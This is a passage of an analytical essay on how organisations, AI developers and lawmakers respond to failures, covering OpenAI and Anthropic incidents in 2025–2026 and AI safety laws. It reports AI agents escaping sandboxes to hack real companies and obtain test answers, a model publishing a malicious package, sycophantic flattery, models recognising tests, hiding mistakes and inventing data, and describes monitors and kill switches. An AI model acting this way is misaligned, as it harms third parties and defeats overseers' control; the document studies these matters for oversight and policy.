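Hospitals have a longer tradition of such reports. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed eight years of investigations at an American academic medical centre. Training made up 20% of the proposed remedies, changes to a process just under 20%, and reinforcement of existing policy 15%. The same types of event kept happening. Most of these events had little to do with software, but the pattern resembles the Therac-25 case, in which the manufacturer began by telling clinics to disable a key.

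Neither study counts proof as a separate remedy, and no published study appears to. The Microsoft figures show that engineers preferred tests and ways of limiting damage, as in the famous cases, but they can't show whether anyone considered proof and rejected it.

### How disasters change the rules

Political scientists have studied governments' responses more thoroughly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. Such events draw attention to a problem, but whether a new policy follows depends largely on who is ready to propose one. In the United States, an organised group of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress talked more about relief than about prevention.

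Public attention to a failure fades within months, while a new technical rule can take years to write. Updating the DO-178B aviation guidelines took almost seven years. Politicians who want to act while people still care tend to pick a proposal that is already written and has supporters. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, for instance, Congress took less than a year and a half to require double hulls on new tankers. American officials had already argued unsuccessfully for double bottoms at international conferences in the 1970s.

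Lawmakers can adopt a remedy that does not fit the accident. When TWA flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and by October Congress had passed new airport security measures. Investigators later concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland found that many of the ideas adopted after the September 2001 attacks had also been around for years.

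A disaster doesn't guarantee real change. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, contains ten case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. Some governments reorganised their agencies or tightened standards, while others made cosmetic changes to hide their inaction. The editors recommend permanent expert bodies to investigate crises, so that the search for causes doesn't start from scratch under political pressure.

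This research fits the famous software failures quite well, though it is not about software. The Therac-25's maker added the kind of hardware lock that the Therac-20 already had. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to adopt the safety management systems that airlines already used. Intel turned to a method that other chip makers were already trying.

However, having a standard for formal proof available was not enough. DO-333 had been out for more than six years when the first 737 MAX crashed, but Congress did not make proof compulsory, and the wrong assumptions lay outside the code anyway. A rule requiring proof therefore probably has to be ready before the accident and also look like an answer to it. Airport security measures, for example, were adopted after TWA 800 while they still looked like an answer to the crash.

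### The failures nobody writes about

All the case histories share a selection problem, because accidents that changed nothing seldom get a book or a paper. Suppose that 1,000 serious software failures happen in a decade and ten of them lead to formal verification. If researchers write up 50 failures, including all ten because they make good stories, formal verification will seem to follow one failure in five, when the true figure is one in a hundred.

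Studies that start from accidents also miss the companies that adopted formal proof without first having an accident. Rockwell Collins, with its NASA-funded trials, is one of them. In 2005 its AAMP7G processor received a certificate to handle unclassified and top secret data at the same time, largely because of a proof that the chip keeps them apart. Miller names no accident that prompted this work, and adds that companies often don't publicise their use of formal methods because they have less to gain from publicity than researchers do.

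Surveys that start from uses of proof have the opposite bias. In *Formal Methods in Industry*, ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues collect successful applications and statements from industry, chosen using their own expertise. The collection helps readers see where proof can work, but it can't show how often companies tried proof and gave up, or had a bad failure and never considered it.

A better study would begin with a complete list of failures, drawn up before anyone looked at the responses. One possible source is the FDA's public database of medical device recalls, which gives a cause and the manufacturer's action for each recall. Researchers would record separately what investigators recommended, what the company promised and what it had done several years later. They would need a category for partial steps such as CrowdStrike's new build check, which would otherwise be counted as testing.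 They would also need a long follow-up, since a two-year study of the Pentium recall would have missed Intel's use of formal verification on the Core i7.

The researchers would also need similar products that had not failed. If ten of 1,000 failed products received proofs within five years, and eight of 1,000 comparable products that had not failed did too, the failures would explain only about two of the ten. The hardest part would be finding out how companies checked their repairs, because recall notices usually list what customers should install but include little about how anyone verified it. A regulator could collect this information by adding a question to its incident form.

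## What AI developers changed after incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have published enough about their own failures for a small version of such a study. OpenAI and Anthropic usually explain what went wrong and list what they changed. Some of the changes are tests, outside reviews or safety cases. Many others either contain the model in a closed computing environment, called a sandbox, or monitor it so that someone can notice what it is doing and stop it. Both kinds of change can limit the damage from a misbehaving model, much as the hardware lock on the Therac-25 did for faulty software.

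### Failures that the tests had missed

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even with bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It released the update because the standard tests gave good results and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

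OpenAI promised to add such a test, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics were good, and to try new versions on volunteers first. Nearly all of these changes are testing, which suited a fault that OpenAI could undo in days by restoring the old version, as Microsoft's engineers often did with Teams.

Pre-release tests had a similar gap in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model that OpenAI had trained to work on one task for a long time, it failed in ways the tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole session, since steps that each look harmless can do harm together. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

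To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is a sensible check, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure because the developers had already seen the replayed failures when they built the monitor.

### Agents that broke into real systems

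In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious failure. AI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the test answers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

OpenAI immediately suspended the research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold. The company had begun to separate risky programs from the internet so that an attacker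 who took over one of them could not reach the internet through that program alone.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Simple detectors now read the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should pause the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Given that expense and the two-week halt in training, low cost does not explain the company's choice of remedies.

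The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, it reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In these incidents, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Its task was to break into a machine belonging to a fictional organisation and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment.

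These three incidents involved six runs. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests as they happened, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A reviewer who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The July search was much broader but still missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

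Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had new safeguards. An automatic monitor now blocks an action if a model seems to be escaping or unexpectedly gains internet access. Outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards must follow several new rules:

- Before every test, they check that the sandbox has no connection to the outside except to the model itself.
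- They confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that cannot succeed by permitted means often looks for others.
- They tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it that something is impossible.

The last rule would have helped in July. A model told "you have no internet access" that then finds a working connection may conclude that the websites it sees are imitations. The instruction "do not use the internet" gives it no reason to draw that conclusion, because a working connection doesn't contradict the instruction.

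A misleading instruction only partly explains what Claude did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of this incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

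Anthropic therefore also added tests of the model's behavior. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The improvement may be real, but the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The test therefore does not show what they would do in a real network.

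Checking training exercises more carefully may also help. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. However, training a model only on flawed exercises probably exaggerates their effect. In the spring, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the exercises it was using.

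### The second pause

OpenAI's new monitoring was soon tested in a real incident on 20 September, when a mistake in the network settings let a model in training reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. In the replay of the Hugging Face breach, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the September incident is better evidence because nobody had designed the monitor around it.

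NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run nevertheless failed to stop automatically, that staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. A model getting out onto the internet would seem to be grounds for such a pause. If so, OpenAI had announced the right rule but could not yet follow it reliably.

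OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. A job loses its permission after a stop order, and every job loses permission if Control Room breaks down.

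The job can run for at most 35 seconds after a stop order, because the software stores recent permissions to reduce traffic. If a stored permission is valid for 35 seconds and the software obtained one a second before the order, the model can produce output for another 34 seconds. This limit is much shorter than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

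OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, brings these measures together. The most capable models now train without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get out of the sandbox, reach the internet, or contact agents they should be isolated from. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

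### How far these checks go

The attacks on OpenAI's containment are tests, with the usual strengths and limits of testing. They have been useful, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists findings of all three kinds: escapes, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks.

A test that found no escapes would be harder to interpret. If 1,000 independent attempts to escape all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. A model with 10,000 comparable opportunities during training could still escape about 30 times. The next model may also be better at escaping than the models that did the testing, so OpenAI has good reason to repeat the attacks continually.

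A safety case should use such results to support a conclusion about the whole training run. To show that a run will not harm anyone outside the company, OpenAI might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will detect it if it does, and that staff can then stop it in time. The evidence could be failed escape attempts, replays of old incidents, and drills. If each protection independently fails one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand.

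The three failures are probably not independent. If they always coincided, the figure in the example would be one in ten. A model capable enough to get past the containment may also be good at misleading the monitor. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together for a similar reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.

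Readers of a good safety case can see where it assumes independence and ask for evidence, an assumption that would be much easier to overlook in a bare list of tests. But a safety case is only as good as its evidence and the people who check it for gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

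The guidelines do contain some definite rules. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists, among others, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, with training blocked above the limit, and records that nobody can alter afterwards. The limits address the problem of models that behave well only when tested, though a developer can count only the cases of recognition it can detect. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the model's later use by staff and customers.

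Unlike automatic tests, a review before release can take account of vague unease. Someone with the power to stop the GPT-4o update might have listened to the testers who found it slightly off. But reviewers who work from the company's own tests will usually miss what those tests miss, and they may also be overruled. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

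### The responses sorted by kind

The table attributes each measure to the company's most recent incident before the announcement. It includes the six smaller cases that OpenAI published together on 16 September.

| Incident | What failed | New testing | Containment or monitoring | Outside review | Safety case | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Tests missed excessive flattery | Yes | No | No | No | No |
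| OpenAI, long-running model, July 2026 | Tests missed unwanted actions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Containment, monitoring and the agents' conduct | Yes | Yes | Intended | No | No |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests, July to September 2026 | Network settings and the models' conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes, by METR | No | No |
| OpenAI, six smaller cases, September 2026 | Models hid mistakes, invented data or shared files without permission | No | No | No | No | No |
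| OpenAI, internet access in training, September 2026 | Network settings and the means of stopping a run | Yes | Yes | METR tested its monitoring | Yes | No |

Five of the six responses included new tests, and four included containment or monitoring. After the six smaller cases, OpenAI mainly promised to report such behaviour faster, which fits none of the table's columns.

Sorting the responses this way is partly arbitrary. In its November account, OpenAI traces its tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face breach, so one could attribute the safety case to that incident. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's view that the August measures were not solely a response to the breach. The company had also found signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Yet its head of research, Mia Glaese,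 told reporters at the time that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another such breach. Both statements may be true, but we can't tell from them which measures OpenAI would have taken without the breach.

The causes are uncertain too. Anyone classifying the Anthropic incidents by cause in July would have attributed them to a badly configured network, but in September they would have listed the models' conduct as the main cause.

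As after other disasters, the companies drew on existing ideas. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries had used safety cases long before that.

### Why nobody announced a proof

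No developer appears to have announced formal verification of any component after one of these incidents. In October, less than two months after its list of remedies, Anthropic published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. These did not include the sandbox that Claude had got out of, and Anthropic presents the proofs as a defence against AI that finds and exploits bugs in ordinary software.

The location of the faults probably explains why the companies did not turn to formal proof. They had the money, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, names both Anthropic and OpenAI among those hoping to verify the world's software with Lean. But even if Anthropic's partner had used a sandbox with a perfect proof, the proof would have assumed the right network settings, and the settings were wrong. Proof would have helped only if someone had also checked that assumption for each test, as Anthropic's partners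 must now do. The models' recklessness would be harder to prevent with proof, since nobody has a precise specification of reasonable conduct on the internet.

Formal verification is more likely to have helped with the Hugging Face breach, because the agents exploited a previously unknown bug in ordinary software. Trying to prove that software correct might have exposed the bug, depending on what the specification covered. But OpenAI would have had to choose that piece of software in advance from all the software around the sandbox.

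Control Room looks even more suitable for a proof. Its main rule fits in one sentence: no job may produce output more than 35 seconds after a stop order. OpenAI put the check into the software that runs the models because that software has a few uniform paths, whereas research jobs are numerous and change all the time. Having few uniform paths also suits a proof, which would have to cover stored permissions, breakdowns, and orders that arrive while a request is under way. Testers could easily miss a rare sequence of events in these cases.

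The theorem would apply only to jobs that go through Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside the system, so the company evidently takes this gap seriously. A proof also would not ensure that anyone gives the order to stop a model. It would guarantee that a model stops within 35 seconds, but in September people took far longer than that to act.

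### Who checks the developers

Nearly all of this record comes from the companies themselves, which decide which incidents to report and when, except where a few new laws require disclosure. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. The company knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring but said nothing until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

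OpenAI then promised clearer rules on how quickly it would publish incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which would have included the Hugging Face breach, can take longer. Both deadlines are still much shorter than some earlier delays. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered some of its six cases on 25 May, almost four months before it published them.

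Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that, according to OpenAI, the cases do not show how often its models behave this way. A company that searches more thoroughly will also report more incidents. A developer that finds none in a thousand transcripts is not necessarily safer than one that finds four in 481 million.

The table omits Google and Meta, which reported similar break-ins. Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* reports that both companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, named Irregular in their disclosures. A testing firm that several companies share can spread both good practice and mistakes among them. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said that the firm had lost no clients and that its ties with them had strengthened.

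Before the summer, critics of the developers had asked for more independent checks. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that a private company was checking its own work. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed the fix, but the institute was unable to verify the final version properly. Transformer objected that the public had to take OpenAI's word that the model was safe, though it did not say that the model was unsafe.

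Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, goes further by letting METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. These terms should let METR look for incidents Anthropic missed and check its account of the known ones. METR also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents by attacking it, and thezvi sums up that test in *AI #192* as "More work left to do."

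Departing staff have criticised the companies too. Financial Express reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September, saying that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity this decade. Several former AI employees then spoke about their own resignations and fears. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the public to trust the leading companies, but added that the risk was serious enough for companies and government to act on it. Neither resignations nor appeals for trust let outsiders check a company's safeguards, so they still need reviews like METR's.

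OpenAI has since proposed common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They would base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published scores on this measure for its models, but they come from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

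## What AI laws and regulators ask for

Unlike OpenAI's proposal, the AI laws several governments have passed carry penalties. They mostly require developers to test models, publish information about risks or report incidents. A few require independent audits, and no major AI statute in Europe or the United States requires formal verification. The exact wording matters because a developer that must let outsiders test its model has much less freedom than one that must only disclose whether outsiders tested it.

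### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets one group of duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The systems must also achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act lets developers set the thresholds.

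The developer must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the developer does this without an outside auditor. An outside body takes part mainly when a biometric system doesn't follow official standards, or when the AI is in a product that outside bodies already inspect, such as a medical device.

The Act does not mention formal methods, but officially recognised technical standards could still introduce them. Such standards have the same legal effect under the Act as they do on the railways. In 2023 the international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. It explains the methods but does not require anyone to use them. A European standards committee could give the methods more force without an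 amendment to the Act.

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", try to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains these duties in more detail. Developers who sign it agree to bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

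The code comes closer to requiring proof than the Act does. It lists techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour as examples of possible safeguards, but developers can choose others.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The timetable for high-risk systems is less settled. The Act originally set August 2026 for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Mills (2026) follows the original dates in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*, which states that the high-risk provisions took effect in August.

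### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

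A company could apparently meet both duties by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators. But if it promises outside tests in its framework, the promise becomes enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to keep such promises vague.

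A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly described amendments to an earlier draft that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires developers to describe outside assessments but not to commission them.

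New York's legislators also amended their bill, the RAISE Act, to remove a requirement that large developers retain third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, CIO Dive reports. A new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication. The New York bill of May 2026 that would require a yearly "third party verifier" brings back an idea that legislators had recently dropped.

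### The breach that California's law did not cover

The law's first serious test came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said that the breach did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" shows why a break-in can fall outside it. The incident must involve one of the following:

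- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

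An AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would not meet the first three conditions. The fourth might apply, but only if the agent had deceived its developer. The developer, which has an obvious interest in the answer, would then have to judge whether the deception had materially raised the risk of a far larger disaster, and it would do so before anyone else saw the evidence.

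In the statute's preamble, the legislature calls timely reports essential to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the statute's definition of a reportable incident mostly leaves out alarming events that have not yet caused deaths. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation, so outsiders still depended largely on the company's account.

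On 4 September, legislators from California, Illinois and New York urged developers to negotiate a shared pace of development with policymakers and let independent third parties verify that they kept to it, Mills reports. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for attacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself asked for changes to SB 53 that would require monitoring of models in training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had already introduced such monitoring, so the requirement would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had not.

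### Auditors and a "kill switch"

On 9 September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise expert organisations as independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which regulates everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may do these audits. They may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for what is being audited at the company they are auditing. Each report must describe the audit's limitations, and auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

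Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Another California law, signed a day later, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). For the most capable models, the state has so far regulated the quality of audits without requiring them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, still opposed the two general laws because national and international standards were unfinished, while OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

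Newsom considered making checks compulsory only after the summer's break-ins. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), dated 18 September, he told a state agency to study whether large developers should have to let verifiers work on their premises and have their safety filings "independently verified". He also told it to consider a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis". An independent organisation would do the verifying, so "verified" means audited here too. An auditor would probably test the switch by ordering a shutdown and timing it. A formal proof could supplement that test, as it could for OpenAI's Control Room, but the order does not call for one.

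The agency's recommendations appeared in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones as state safety standards, independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", and emergency shutdowns. CalMatters adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. A shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

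None of this is binding yet. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The ideas are mostly old, which fits the pattern Birkland found after other disasters. Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislators drafted compulsory audits in 2025, but no comparable draft would have required proof from AI developers.

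### Early access in Washington

The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) recounts that President Trump abruptly postponed signing an order on AI oversight in late May 2026. The order that followed in June called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

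In practice the government had more power than the order suggests. An October Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably treat the voluntary tests as compulsory.

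The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so developers cannot plan their evidence in advance, as was also the case at Darlington. The administration's public position remained close to self-regulation, an approach that leading AI executives endorsed when they met Trump at the end of September, according to WilmerHale.

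The table compares the duties. SB 813 and AB 1405 are missing because they impose no duties on developers.

| Rule | Tests and assessments | Checks by outsiders | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required before sale | Required for a minority of systems | Within 15 days, sooner for the gravest cases |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Required | Expected under the voluntary code, with exceptions | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
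| California, SB 53 | Developer publishes a summary of its own | Developer discloses whether it used any | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Developer publishes its safety framework | Yearly audit required for large developers | Required |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Government access before release, voluntary on paper | The government does the testing | Not its subject |

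### Better investigations and graded audits

In California, an incident report only has to contain four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer can supply all of this without explaining the cause, whereas finding the cause was the Ariane board's main task.

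LaRoche (2026) makes a similar complaint in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*: the laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports, but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Anthropic's break-ins show why evidence matters. The company corrected its first explanation in September, but might not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after a month.

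GovAI, a research organisation, recommends seven reforms. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents, including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. They would have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. Governments would require more reliable ways of tracing an attack to a particular AI agent. They would also try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs were made and the lessons shared.

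Legal protection for reports is probably the hardest of these to get right. A company that expects the attorney general to sue will write as little as it can, so some protection could produce much better reports. But people harmed by an AI agent may need the same reports to win compensation. One compromise could protect the report while leaving the underlying records available to courts.

A loose definition of near misses could overwhelm a small state office with trivial cases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort such information among the decisions California still has to make. The report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules that might soon be out of date. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on the law capturing incidents like those of 2026. The report accepts that California must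 ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Audits could supply some of the missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels. They regard the lowest as the best of current practice and want it as a baseline for all developers near the frontier. They think the leading companies should soon move to the second level, at which auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Laws do not yet use these levels, so a rule that only requires "an audit" could mean anything from a few days with a public product to months of access to internal records.

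Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit supervisor, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's panel similarly proposed licences that the state could withdraw, and suggested considering whether officials should assign auditors to developers. At a state hearing, according to CalMatters, a member of METR's staff admitted that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would reduce this pressure, but a small office might choose auditors who don't understand the systems.

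### Tests before release or observation afterwards

Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks regulators put too much weight on what happens before release. Stoica wants AI law to work like criminal law, which punishes people for committing crimes rather than for being able to. Anyone certifying a model before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and situation it will meet, including tools that do not exist yet. Stoica would keep tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what systems do in use.

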